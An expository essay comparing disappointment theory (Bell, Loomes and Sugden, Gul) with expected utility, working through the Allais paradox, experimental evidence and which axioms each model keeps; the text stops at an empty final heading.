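# Disappointment theory as a rival to expected utility

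## Expected utility, the independence axiom and the Allais paradox

Disappointment theory is a family of models of choice under risk in which people value an outcome less when it falls short of what they expected from the gamble. A $50 prize pleases someone who expected $10 and disappoints someone who expected $1,000. David Bell published one version in 1985, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden another in 1986, and Faruk Gul a third in 1991.

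All three depart from expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality", meaning the theory of how to pursue one's ends well, whatever they are. A companion entry in the encyclopedia points out that classical economics often uses expected utility instead to describe how people actually choose. An experiment in which people break the theory is evidence against it as a description, but the number of people who break it doesn't settle whether they are making a mistake.

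### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a list of outcomes, here sums of money, with their probabilities, such as a 10% chance of $5 million and a 90% chance of nothing. A mixture of two lotteries is the lottery that results from picking one of them by chance and then playing it. If a coin flip decides between $100 for sure and a 50% chance of $200, the mixture is a 50% chance of $100, a 25% chance of $200 and a 25% chance of nothing.

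In expected utility theory, each outcome x has a numerical utility u(x), and the value of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions that an agent's preferences must meet for such a u to exist.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good.
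- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: mixing P and Q with the same third lottery R, in the same proportion, never changes which of them the agent prefers.

By the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by expected utility for some function u. Choosing a zero and a unit determines u uniquely, as with a temperature scale.

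The theorem constructs u from the agent's choices among lotteries, so a risk-averse agent's u already includes the risk aversion. The theorem is easily misread as showing that a rational agent averages the satisfaction each sum of money brings. *On The Independence Axiom*, a forum post that argues for dropping the fourth axiom, explains this confusion well, along with why the theorem depends mostly on independence.

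### Why independence makes preferences linear

In this example, the best outcome is $5 million, with utility 1, and the worst is $0, with utility 0. By continuity, $1 million for sure is exactly as good as some gamble between the two. If that gamble gives a 90% chance of $5 million and a 10% chance of $0, the utility of $1 million is 0.9.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise. A lottery offers an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. By independence, replacing the $1 million in this lottery with the 90% chance of $5 million makes the lottery no better or worse for the agent, because the other components stay the same. The only outcomes left are $5 million and nothing, and the chance of $5 million is 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.9 = 0.901. This equals the original lottery's expected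 utility when $5 million has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0. Any lottery over these three outcomes can be reduced in the same way to a chance of $5 million, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

Expected utility is linear in probabilities, which means that moving one percentage point of probability from nothing to $1 million adds the same amount to a lottery's value, 0.009, whether the chance of winning the million rises from 10% to 11% or from 99% to 100%. An agent who values the second increase more than the first does not maximize expected utility.

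### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed a pair of choices aimed at that last percentage point. He gave the amounts in francs, but the usual version uses dollars. Each option works like a draw of one ticket from a hundred.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| B | nothing | $5M | $1M |
| C | $1M | $1M | nothing |
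| D | nothing | $5M | nothing |

Lottery A pays $1 million for sure, while lottery B gives an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Lottery C gives an 11% chance of $1 million and lottery D a 10% chance of $5 million, and both otherwise pay nothing. Many people choose both A over B and D over C.

No utility function fits both choices. Set u(0) = 0, u($1M) = 1 and u($5M) = w. Choosing A over B requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10w, so 0.11 > 0.10w, and w must be below 1.1. Choosing D over C requires 0.10w > 0.11, so w must be above 1.1. The contradiction doesn't depend on the utility values chosen, because A's expected utility minus B's is 0.11 − 0.10w, and so is C's minus D's.

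In the table, A and B pay the same on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the first eleven tickets, A matches C and B matches D. The two choices therefore differ only in the prize that both options share on the last 89 tickets, which is why economists call this the common consequence effect. The argument for independence is that those 89 tickets cannot give the agent a reason to prefer one option to the other, because both options pay the same on them.

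### How often people choose this way

In a 1989 experiment, John Conlisk put Allais's choices, with the original huge and hypothetical prizes, to 236 people. Of these, 43.6% chose A and D, while 6.8% chose B and C, which violates expected utility theory in the opposite direction. If carelessness alone explained the violations, the two figures should be roughly equal.

Further experiments make the evidence less clear. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is "a fragile empirical finding". Their manuscript lists each experiment in a slightly larger set of 83. In Conlisk's pilot with 49 people and small real payments, 4.1% chose A and D and 6.1% chose B and C. When he described the original choices in three stages to 212 people, the Allais pattern fell to 10.8%,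 against 17.0% for the reverse. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller ran low-stakes versions in a student laboratory, and more than nine in ten participants chose consistently with expected utility.

In Blavatskyy and colleagues' regression on the pooled data, describing the options as simple lists of probabilities, rather than in stages or as frequencies, raises the share choosing A and D by 13.5 percentage points. Large payoffs and a middle prize close to the top one also raise it. In Allais's version, B replaces an 11% chance of the sure million with a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In experiments that split the replaced probability evenly between the top prize and nothing, people tend to show the reverse pattern, choosing B and C.

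McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, divide the same literature by whether experiments used Allais's own probabilities. In the 34 that did, the share choosing A and D exceeded the share choosing B and C by 17.4 percentage points on average. In the 47 that used other probabilities, the average difference was −3.05 points, a slight reversal. The researchers then ran a new experiment that asked 2,102 people online how large the top prize would have to be to make a gamble exactly as good as a safer alternative, across 20 combinations of probabilities. The familiar effect appeared near Allais's probabilities but was small, and it became a substantial reverse effect as the odds of the top prize worsened.

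Another worry is that the pattern is just noise. This mainly concerns a related problem, also due to Allais, called the common ratio effect: people prefer $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Dividing all the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so someone who maximizes expected utility but makes errors will err more often in the second choice. If this person picks the $3,000 option 80% of the time in the first choice and 60% in the second, they will show the apparent violation, $3,000 then $4,000, in 32% of trials and the opposite pattern in only 12%, even though their underlying preferences satisfy expected utility. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this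 problem by asking 900 people for valuations instead of choices, and found no systematic common ratio preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that the valuation method has biases of its own. They propose a stricter test on choices, which counts an effect only when at least half the participants choose the safe option in the first pair and fewer than half choose it in the second. The effect appears in 41% of 143 common ratio designs under this test, and its reverse appears in 7%. In the 2024 valuation team's own choice data, the effect and its reverse each appear in 10% of designs.

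The noise argument has less force against the A–D choices. The gap in expected utility is the same in both pairs, so errors of equal size cannot explain a difference between them. But McGranaghan and colleagues found in 2026 that errors were larger in the choice with the sure option. *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, by Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on this point. They had 115 Zurich students make every choice eleven times, and used response times and choice frequencies to identify preferences that a very broad class of noise models could not explain away. In two of their three common consequence problems, clearly more people truly preferred the risky option when there was no sure option than when there was one (52% against 37% in one problem, 53% against 34% in the other). In the third there was no difference.

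Many people show the Allais pattern in choices with numbers close to Allais's own, but the pattern weakens or reverses elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with expected utility, which rules the pattern out everywhere, or with any rival theory that predicts it everywhere.

### Betweenness, quasi-convexity and stochastic dominance

A theory can give up independence and still keep some of its structure, most importantly betweenness, the condition that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as each of them. Suppose someone finds $40 for sure exactly as good as a 50% chance of $100, which makes $40 that lottery's certainty equivalent. An even mixture of the two gives a 50% chance of $40, a 25% chance of $100 and a 25% chance of nothing. By betweenness, this mixture is also exactly as good as $40. Unlike betweenness, independence also requires a 50% chance of $40 to be as good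 as a 25% chance of $100, because these come from mixing each of the original lotteries equally with nothing.

Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, describe the betweenness axiom as neutrality toward mixing. Lotteries over three fixed prizes can be plotted on a graph, with the probability of the worst prize on one axis and of the best on the other. Under expected utility, the lines of equally good lotteries are straight and parallel. Betweenness keeps them straight but lets their slopes differ. Because Allais's two choices are in different parts of the graph, betweenness is compatible with choosing A and D.

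A weaker condition again is quasi-convexity: a mixture of two lotteries is never better than the better of the two. Given continuity, it follows from betweenness. Suppose P is at least as good as Q but some mixture M of them beats both. Somewhere on the way from M to Q there must be a lottery N exactly as good as P. But M is then a mixture of P and N, so betweenness makes it exactly as good as P, which contradicts the supposition. (Some economists attach the label "quasi-convex preferences" to the opposite attitude, a liking for mixtures.)

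People do not reliably obey the independence axiom. Going by the average valuations that McGranaghan and colleagues collected in 2026, $15 for sure is as good as a 50% chance of $38. Yet a mixture of the two, with an 80% chance of $15, a 10% chance of $38 and a 10% chance of nothing, is better than either. With a top prize of $29 instead of $38, the mixture would be as good as the sure $15.

Stochastic dominance is the hardest of these conditions to give up. One lottery dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of paying any given amount or more, and a higher chance for some amount. An 11% chance of $5 million dominates both C and D, and an agent who preferred C or D to it would be giving up a chance of more money for nothing in return. Neither C nor D dominates the other, since C has the better chance of at least $1 million and D has the better chance of $5 million. The same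 is true of A and B. Someone who chooses A and D therefore violates independence without choosing a lottery that is dominated by its alternative.

### Why nothing is worse in B than in D

People who choose A often explain, much as *On The Independence Axiom* does, that taking B means giving up a sure $1 million for a gamble that could leave them with nothing. Taking D doesn't require giving up a sure million. Drawing ticket 1 is a calamity for a holder of B, who had a 99% chance of at least $1 million and an average prize of $1.39 million. A holder of D already had a 90% chance of nothing, so drawing ticket 1 is roughly what they expected.

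Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) offer another reading. They argue from laboratory experiments that people are averse to receiving nothing at all, and that certainty itself attracts them only weakly or not at all. An aversion to any chance of receiving nothing would also favour A over B, while leaving C and D on a more equal footing because both carry that chance. Disappointment theory differs in that how bad it is to receive nothing depends on the other possible outcomes of the lottery.

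A crude calculation shows that this could work. Suppose winning nothing lowers utility by an extra d units in B, but not in C or D. Choosing A over B now requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10w − 0.01d, so w must be below 1.1 + 0.1d, while choosing D over C still requires w above 1.1. With d = 1, any w between 1.1 and 1.2 fits both choices. But the size of d is arbitrary, and so is the assumption that nobody holding C or D is disappointed. A theory of disappointment has to derive the amount of disappointment in each lottery from the lottery itself.

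## Disappointment as a felt cost: Bell, and Loomes and Sugden

Bell's *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985, reprinted in 1988) opens with the example of an employee who receives a $5,000 bonus. The employee is delighted if they expected nothing and disappointed if they expected $10,000.

Someone with an even chance of $2,000 or nothing might swap it for a sure $950, which is $50 less than the gamble pays on average. The usual explanation is that the second thousand dollars matters less to them than the first. Bell argues that the $50 can instead be a premium people pay to avoid possible disappointment.

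### Bell's linear formula

Wang (1989) works through Bell's derivation in *A Study of the Disappointment Model in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*. A lottery pays x with probability p and a smaller sum y otherwise, so its average payoff is px + (1−p)y. Bell isolates disappointment by assuming that every extra dollar is worth as much as the last.

An agent who gets y falls short of the average by p(x−y). If each dollar of shortfall hurts by d, the disappointment costs d·p(x−y). An agent who gets x beats the average by (1−p)(x−y), and if each dollar of excess pleases by e, the elation is worth e·(1−p)(x−y). Multiplying each feeling by its probability and adding both to the average payoff gives the value of the lottery:

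px + (1−p)y − k·p(1−p)(x−y), where k = d − e.

When k is zero, the two feelings cancel out, and the agent cares only about the average. For the person who is indifferent between $950 and the even chance of $2,000, the formula gives 1,000 − 500k = 950, so k is 0.1.

An agent with a positive k is risk-averse even though each extra dollar is worth the same to them. With k = 0.5, an even chance of $1,000 or nothing is worth $375 to them. An analyst who assumed expected utility would conclude that $375 has half the utility of $1,000, and would mistake the agent's dislike of disappointment for a declining value of money.

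Wang applies the formula to the common ratio problem, using data from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Of their 95 participants, 80% preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but 65% preferred the $4,000 gamble when both chances were divided by four. The first preference requires 3,000 > 3,200 − 640k, so k must be above 0.3125. The second requires k to be below about 0.65, so any value between these limits predicts both majority choices.

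Under the linear formula, getting nothing is about equally disappointing whether you had a 10% chance of $10,000 or a 99.9% chance of $1,001, because both gambles pay about $1,000 on average. But most people would surely feel worse about losing the second. Bell therefore also has a more general model, in which the strength of each feeling can depend directly on the probability of winning as well as on how far the outcome is from the average.

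### Loomes and Sugden's general form

Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, developed the same idea independently for lotteries with any number of outcomes. The agent values a lottery at the average of

u(x) + D(u(x) − ū),

where ū is the lottery's average utility and D turns the distance from that average into a feeling. Here u(x) is what Starmer (2000), in a survey of alternatives to expected utility, calls "basic" utility, the utility of x considered apart from anything else the lottery might have paid. It is not the same as von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, which already includes the agent's whole attitude to risk.

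D is zero at zero and rises with the outcome. Loomes and Sugden also assume that D is concave below zero and convex above, so a shortfall twice as large is at least twice as disappointing, and an excess twice as large is at least twice as elating.

If D is a single straight line, D(h) = ch, the agent still maximizes expected utility, because deviations from an average always average to zero, and so elation and disappointment do too. The theory differs from expected utility only if D has a kink or a curve.

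The simplest kink gives D a slope of d below zero and e above it. Because the average excess over the mean equals the average shortfall below it, the value of any lottery becomes

average utility − k × expected shortfall below the average,

again with k = d − e. For two outcomes, and with utility equal to money, this is Bell's formula.

### The Allais choices again

The theory has to explain why many people choose A, the sure $1 million, over B, but D over C. Let $1 million have utility 1 and $5 million utility 1.15.

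| Lottery | Average utility | Expected shortfall | Value at k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.005 | 0.0145 | 0.998 |
| C | 0.110 | 0.0979 | 0.061 |
| D | 0.115 | 0.1035 | 0.063 |

Moving from A to B raises average utility by 0.005, and so does moving from C to D. But the first move adds 0.0145 to the expected shortfall, and the second adds only 0.0056. For any k between about 0.35 and 0.89, the first move is bad and the second is good. The shortfall follows from each lottery's outcomes and probabilities, so nobody has to judge separately how disappointing the lottery is.

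The calculation depends on the utility of $5 million, which must lie between 1.11 and 1.19 at k = 0.5. A more cautious person chooses A and C, and a bolder one chooses B and D. The logarithmic utility function that Laciana and Weber (2008) use for these choices in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes* puts $5 million at about 1.12, so the range isn't absurd. They also cite an experiment by Israel Finkelshtain and Eli Feinerman with 180 farmers, in which the 46 with moderate attitudes to risk violated expected utility, while the 112 strongly risk-averse and 22 risk-seeking farmers did not. This is roughly what one would expect if only people in a middle range show the pattern.

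A curve without a kink can also rank A above B and D above C. If D(h) = h³, elation and disappointment of the same size cancel exactly, but A is worth 1 and B 0.995, while C is worth 0.186 and D 0.225. This happens because B has a small chance of a very large shortfall and D has a small chance of a very large excess. Someone with this cubic function also values long shots above their average utility, as buyers of lottery tickets might, while someone with the kinked form and a positive k never does.

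In Laciana and Weber's model, people compare what they got with the best outcome the lottery could have paid, and they feel no elation. The model produces the Allais pattern only if disappointment grows more and more slowly as the gap widens, the reverse of what Loomes and Sugden assume. So we can't tell from the Allais choices alone how disappointment grows, because the answer depends on what people compare their outcome with.

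A bigger problem is that disappointment theory predicts the Allais pattern in places where people tend to show the opposite one. Suppose B replaces a 20% chance of the middle prize with a 10% chance of the top prize and a 10% chance of nothing. Even splits like this tend to produce the reverse pattern in experiments. In the kinked form with k = 0.5, an agent chooses B over A only if the top prize has a utility above 2.91, but chooses D over C if it is above 2.18. Agents whose utility for the top prize falls between these values will therefore choose A and D, and no agent will choose B and C. The cubic version also predicts the wrong direction. Starmer notes that, under Loomes and Sugden's assumptions, the lines of equally good lotteries generally tend to fan out across the graph, growing steeper as the lotteries get better.

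### Which axioms fail

Independence has to fail, or the theory couldn't fit the Allais choices. Betweenness fails too. Take k = 0.5 and two lotteries, with outcomes in units of utility:

- L1 gives a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of 0. Its average is 0.9 and its expected shortfall 0.09, so it is worth 0.855.
- L2 gives a 10% chance of 2.745 and a 90% chance of 0.745. Its average is 0.945 and its expected shortfall 0.18, so it is also worth 0.855.

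Betweenness implies that an even mixture of the two lotteries would also be worth 0.855. The mixture has an average of 0.9225 and an expected shortfall of 0.126, so it is worth 0.8595. This is more than either lottery is worth, which violates both betweenness and quasi-convexity.

The extra value comes from the change in what the agent expects. Mixing raises the expectation attached to L1's outcomes by 0.0225, which hurts only in the 10% of cases where L1 pays nothing. It lowers the expectation attached to L2's outcomes by the same amount, which helps in the 90% of cases where L2 pays 0.745. The calculation assumes that the agent learns only the final outcome, not which lottery produced it.

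Chauveau and Nalpas (2010) show in *Disappointment Models* that independence still holds among lotteries with the same average utility. Mixing such lotteries leaves the agent's expectation unchanged, and for a fixed expectation a lottery's value is an ordinary average over its outcomes. They make this restricted independence an axiom of their own theory, which gives it a foundation that the original models lacked.

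Stochastic dominance can also fail, which is much harder to accept. At k = 1.5, a 10% chance of 1 and otherwise nothing is worth 0.1 − 1.5 × 0.09 = −0.035. The agent would turn down a free lottery ticket because the harm from the hope it creates outweighs the value of the chance of winning. This can happen even when D rises everywhere with the outcome, as it does with d = 2 and e = 0.5, which still gives k = 1.5.

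Keeping k between 0 and 1 does prevent it. The value of a lottery in the kinked form can be rewritten as

(1−k) × average utility + k × average utility with every outcome above the mean cut down to the mean.

Improving a lottery's outcomes or making its better outcomes more likely raises both averages. A dominating lottery therefore always ranks higher, as long as neither weight is negative. The values of k that fit the Allais and common ratio choices above are all below 1, so an agent can show both patterns without choosing a dominated lottery.

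Completeness and transitivity hold whatever the value of k, because each lottery gets a single number that doesn't depend on the alternatives, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest number. In regret theory, which Bell, and Loomes and Sugden, had proposed in 1982, the value of an option depends on what the agent could have had instead, so preferences can form a cycle.

### Telling disappointment from regret

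Disappointment comes from comparing an outcome with what the same option might have paid, and regret from comparing it with what another option would have paid. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) separates the two with an example in which each of five events has a 20% chance.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Event 4 | Event 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
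| Action 1 | $250 | $100 | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Action 2 | $0 | $250 | $100 | $100 | $50 |

Both actions pay $100 on average. Someone who picks action 1 and sees event 2 gets that average, so they have nothing to be disappointed about, but they regret missing $250. If event 5 happens, they are disappointed to get half of what they expected, but have no reason for regret because action 2 would have paid the same.

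The two actions are identical as lotteries, so they must be equally good in disappointment theory, but they needn't be in regret theory. Someone who chooses action 2 risks one regret of $250, while someone who chooses action 1 risks a regret of $150 and another of $100. A person who minds large regrets more than in proportion to their size will choose action 1. An experimenter can therefore test for regret by changing which payoffs fall on the same event while keeping the probabilities of each option's payoffs the same.

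Most of the evidence against expected utility came from experiments that weren't designed to test either theory. Loomes and Sugden (1987), in *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty*, reported an experiment designed to look for both emotions and indicate their relative importance. Measuring regret was harder than the table suggests. Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, pointed out that experiments that seemed to find effects from rearranging payoffs had not controlled for event-splitting, in which people give an outcome more or less weight depending on how many separate events it is spread over, even when its total probability stays the same.

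The evidence that people feel disappointment is stronger than the evidence that it guides their choices. Zeelenberg and colleagues describe experiments, by Inman, Dyer and Jia and by Taylor, in which people's valuation of an outcome depended on how it compared with both their expectations and the option they had turned down. But in 2000, Zeelenberg and colleagues could find virtually no research specifically on how disappointment affects decisions. The Allais choices fit the theory but don't show that disappointment causes them.

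### The case that this is rational

Loomes and Sugden wrote that many violations of expected utility can be "defended as rational and dynamically consistent behaviour". Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007) summarise the argument in *Eliciting Gul’s Theory of Disappointment Aversion by the Tradeoff Method*. People get satisfaction both from what they receive and from how it compares with what they expected. If they anticipate both and consistently maximize the total satisfaction they expect, it's hard to see what is irrational about that aim. Bell took a similar view, and meant his model to advise decision makers as well as describe them.

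Disappointment theory offers a direct reply to the argument for independence in the Allais choices. The 89 tickets on which A and B pay the same do give the agent a reason to choose between A and B, because those tickets affect how bad it feels to draw the losing ticket.

The claim of dynamic consistency concerns gambles that unfold in stages. Kahneman and Tversky told 141 people about a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with nothing. Those who got through would choose between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, and 78% chose the sure $3,000. Over the whole game, this is a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000, and when the choice was presented in that form, a majority had preferred the 20% chance of $4,000.

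Disappointment may explain the difference. A player who survives the first stage now expects thousands of dollars and could be badly let down by the gamble. In Bell's formula with k = 0.5, the gamble is then worth $2,880, less than the sure $3,000. A player who foresees this will plan to take the $3,000 and will stick to the plan. The one-stage version offers the same overall chances of the same sums, but there the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $480 and the 25% chance of $3,000 about $469, so the same person chooses the chance of $4,000.

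How well this defence works depends on how strong the feelings are. In the Allais calculation with k = 0.5, drawing the losing ticket in B causes disappointment worth at least half the utility of $1 million, on top of not having the money, which is a lot for a feeling that presumably fades. With Laciana and Weber's logarithmic utility, a k just above 0.14 is enough, and the disappointment need only be worth about a seventh of the utility of the million. This is easier to believe, but still a lot. If the actual feeling is weaker, a person who chooses A and D is giving up too much to avoid it, even by Loomes and Sugden's standard. Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt note that others who accept that people violate expected utility, including Leonard Savage and Kahneman and Tversky, have been more reluctant to abandon the theory as a standard of rational choice.

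People can also protect themselves from disappointment by expecting less, and Bell wrote that those especially averse to it may learn to be pessimistic. Zeelenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which psychology students estimated their scores on a test right after taking it, and again just before getting the results. They lowered their estimates the second time, but only if they had been told that the test predicted success as a psychologist rather than as a lawyer. Both Bell's linear formula and Loomes and Sugden's general form fix the expectation at the lottery's average, so neither allows for people lowering their expectations. Someone who could lower their expectation to $950 for the even chance of $2,000 would have less reason to give up $50 for certainty.

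## Disappointment aversion as a pattern of preference: Gul

*A Theory of Disappointment Aversion* (Gul 1991) starts from choices, whereas Bell, and Loomes and Sugden, start from a feeling and work out what choices it would lead to. Gul's theory is a set of axioms on preferences between lotteries, like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and an agent could satisfy them all without ever feeling disappointed. "Disappointment aversion" refers to a pattern of preference in which outcomes worse than the lottery itself get more weight than their probabilities. The theory adds a single parameter, beta, to expected utility.

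The reference point changes too. In the kinked model of the previous section, a lottery is worth its average utility minus k times the expected shortfall below that average. Sarver (2024), in *Responses to Puzzles*, a set of lecture slides, derives a very similar expression for Gul's theory:

v = average utility − β × expected shortfall below v.

Here v is the value of the lottery, which equals the utility of its certainty equivalent. An outcome disappoints if the agent prefers the certainty equivalent to that outcome.

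### When mixing is still harmless

Suppose someone is indifferent between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or nothing. The lottery then splits into a part that is better than the whole, winning $100, and a part that is worse, winning nothing. If a lottery worth $40 to this person has more outcomes, each part can itself be a lottery, the better one over outcomes worth at least $40 and the worse one over outcomes worth at most $40.

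Routledge and Zin (2003), in *Generalized Disappointment Aversion and Asset Prices*, restate the weakened independence axiom in terms of this split. Suppose an agent likes P at least as much as Q. Mixing each with the same sure sum, in the same proportion, must preserve that ranking if two conditions hold:

- P and Q give the same total probability of a disappointing outcome.
- The mixing doesn't move any of their outcomes from the disappointing side to the elating side, or the other way.

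Let P be the even chance of $100 or nothing, and Q an even chance of $80 or $10. Each has a 50% chance of disappointing. If each is mixed with a sure $50, $100 and $80 are still good news and $0 and $10 are still bad news, so the axiom applies. It doesn't apply to a comparison between P and a sure $40, because the sure $40 cannot disappoint. Mixing in a chance of nothing also turns the $40 into good news, when it was neither good nor bad news as a certainty.

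A further axiom, symmetry, requires the agent to rank certain lotteries the same way whether they are mixed with the best possible prize or the worst. These are lotteries whose prizes would all disappoint in the first mixture and all elate in the second. With symmetry, the theory needs only one utility function and one number. Routledge and Zin show that without it, the theory would need a second function to measure how bad each shortfall is.

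### Solving for v

The axioms lead to a weighted average. Multiply each outcome's utility by its probability, multiply again by 1 + β if the outcome disappoints, and add up. Then divide by

1 + β × (probability of a disappointing outcome),

so that the weights sum to one. Beta can be any number above −1. Zero gives expected utility, and a negative beta puts extra weight on the good outcomes instead.

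Because v is on both sides of the equation, the agent has to know which outcomes disappoint to calculate v, but that depends on v itself. One can guess which outcomes disappoint, compute v and check that the guess was right. When beta is positive there is only one solution, because raising v increases the expected shortfall, so the right-hand side of the first equation falls as the left-hand side rises.

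With two outcomes, no guess is needed. If each dollar is worth as much as the last and β is 0.5, P, the even chance of $100, is worth 50 ÷ 1.25 = $40, as in the example. Q is worth $38. After mixing with the sure $50, P is worth $44.44 and Q $43.33, so P still ranks above Q. But mixing P and a sure $40, which are equally good, with an equal chance of nothing makes them unequal. P becomes a 25% chance of $100, worth $18.18, and the sure $40 becomes a 50% chance of $40, worth $16. Explaining the Allais choices requires this failure of independence.

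### The Allais choices once more

Let $1 million have utility 1 and $5 million utility 1.15, as before, and set β to 1. To value lottery B, the one with a 1% chance of nothing, we have to guess which outcomes disappoint. If only getting nothing disappoints, B is worth 1.005 ÷ 1.01 = 0.995. This is less than the utility of $1 million, so the $1 million elates and the guess is right. If the $1 million disappointed as well, B would be worth 0.997, but $1 million would still be better than the lottery, so it couldn't be a disappointment.

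| Lottery | Average utility | Chance of disappointment | Value at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.005 | 1% | 0.995 |
| C | 0.110 | 89% | 0.0582 |
| D | 0.115 | 90% | 0.0605 |

The agent chooses A and D. Going from A to B raises the average by 0.5% but the divisor by 1%. Going from C to D raises the average by 4.5% and the divisor by only about 0.5%, because the chance of disappointment is already high in C.

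At this utility for $5 million, every beta above 0.5 gives the same two choices. The common ratio problem also requires only that beta be high enough. If utility equals money, the agent prefers $3,000 for sure to an 80% chance of $4,000 whenever beta is above one third, and prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000 at every beta. Bell's k, by contrast, had to stay below an upper limit in both problems.

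### What survives besides independence

Gul's model preserves completeness and transitivity, as the earlier models do, as well as continuity. It also satisfies stochastic dominance for any permitted β. In the kinked model with k = 1.5, a free ticket with a 10% chance of winning was worth less than nothing. In Gul's model with β = 1.5, the same ticket is worth 0.1 ÷ 2.35, or about 0.043, and a larger β only moves that value towards zero. Raising the agent's hopes can't make the ticket worse than no ticket, because the agent measures disappointment from what the ticket is worth.

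The theory also keeps betweenness, and therefore quasi-convexity. Two equally good lotteries have the same v by definition, so mixing them doesn't change the reference point. With the reference point fixed, a lottery's value is an ordinary average over its outcomes. In the kinked model, equally good lotteries can have different averages, so mixing them can change what the agent expects.

### Beta and risk aversion

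Gul shows that risk aversion implies disappointment aversion, so an agent who dislikes risk everywhere cannot have a negative β. The converse doesn't hold. Someone with β = 0.5 whose utility is the square of the money would value the even chance of $100 at about $63, more than its average payoff.

Beta matters most for small bets. If each dollar is worth the same and β is 0.5, the agent accepts an even chance of winning or losing only when the possible win is at least one and a half times the possible loss, whether the stakes are $10 or $10,000. Expected utility has trouble explaining this caution over small stakes, because a smooth utility function is nearly straight over small sums. So, as Matthew Rabin showed in 2000, an expected-utility maximiser who turns down modestly favourable small bets at every level of wealth must also turn down extremely favourable large ones.

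Sarver warns that most people don't consider this puzzle solved. Someone offered a small bet faces plenty of other risks that day, and if they consider the bet together with these, their aversion to it largely disappears. Routledge and Zin find a related problem in asset prices. American shares have historically returned about 7% a year and bonds 0.8%, and the beta needed to explain such a large gap seems unreasonably high. In the theory, people are especially cautious when the alternative is certain, but what they will be able to consume next year is never certain. In Routledge and Zin's generalization, an outcome is disappointing only when it is well below the certainty equivalent. This change alone doesn't improve the model much, and it fits the asset data only when they also let the riskiness of economic growth vary over time.

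### Two other ways to write v

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues found a formula that doesn't have v on both sides. When β is positive, the formula uses a family of utility functions, each with a kink at a different point, above which further gains count for 1/(1 + β) as much. Each function gives the lottery an expected-utility certainty equivalent, and the lowest of these is the lottery's certainty equivalent in Gul's theory.

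For the even chance of $100 with β = 0.5, a kink at $20 gives $45, a kink at $40 gives $40 and a kink at $70 gives $45 again. The minimum is at $40, where the kink equals the value of the lottery. So the agent acts like someone who is unsure of their own attitude to risk and uses the most cautious one. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also show that when such an agent picks the best option from a convex set, as in a standard portfolio problem, some more risk-averse expected utility maximizer would pick it too. We therefore can't tell from a single investment decision of this kind whether an investor is averse to disappointment or just has a more sharply curved utility function.

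Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues (2025), in *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles*, connect the theory to a statistic that econometricians already used. An average is the point at which the expected excess above it equals the expected shortfall below it. An expectile is a point at which these are in some other fixed ratio, and v is the expectile at which

expected elation = (1 + β) × expected disappointment.

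In the $40 example, the expected elation is half of $60, or $30, and the expected disappointment is half of $40, or $20. Their ratio is 1.5, as it should be.

Bellini and colleagues object that none of the original axioms is explicitly about disappointment, and that the word comes in only when one looks at the formula. They propose an axiom called "disappointment hedging". Suppose X and Y are equally good, and W disappoints in exactly the same circumstances as X. Then averaging Y with W must be at least as good as averaging X with W. For example, if X and W both pay $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and Y does the opposite, averaging X with W changes nothing, while averaging Y with W gives a sure $50. This doesn't conflict with betweenness, which concerns choosing between two lotteries at random rather than averaging their payoffs.

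Together with some standard conditions, the axiom yields the theory with a beta of zero or more. A larger beta means a stronger preference for options that can't disappoint. The result also covers outcomes other than money, such as a rejected manuscript or a failed treatment. I would be cautious about inferring that people feel disappointment, because the axiom restricts choices, and someone could hedge this way without feeling anything.

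### Is beta a constant?

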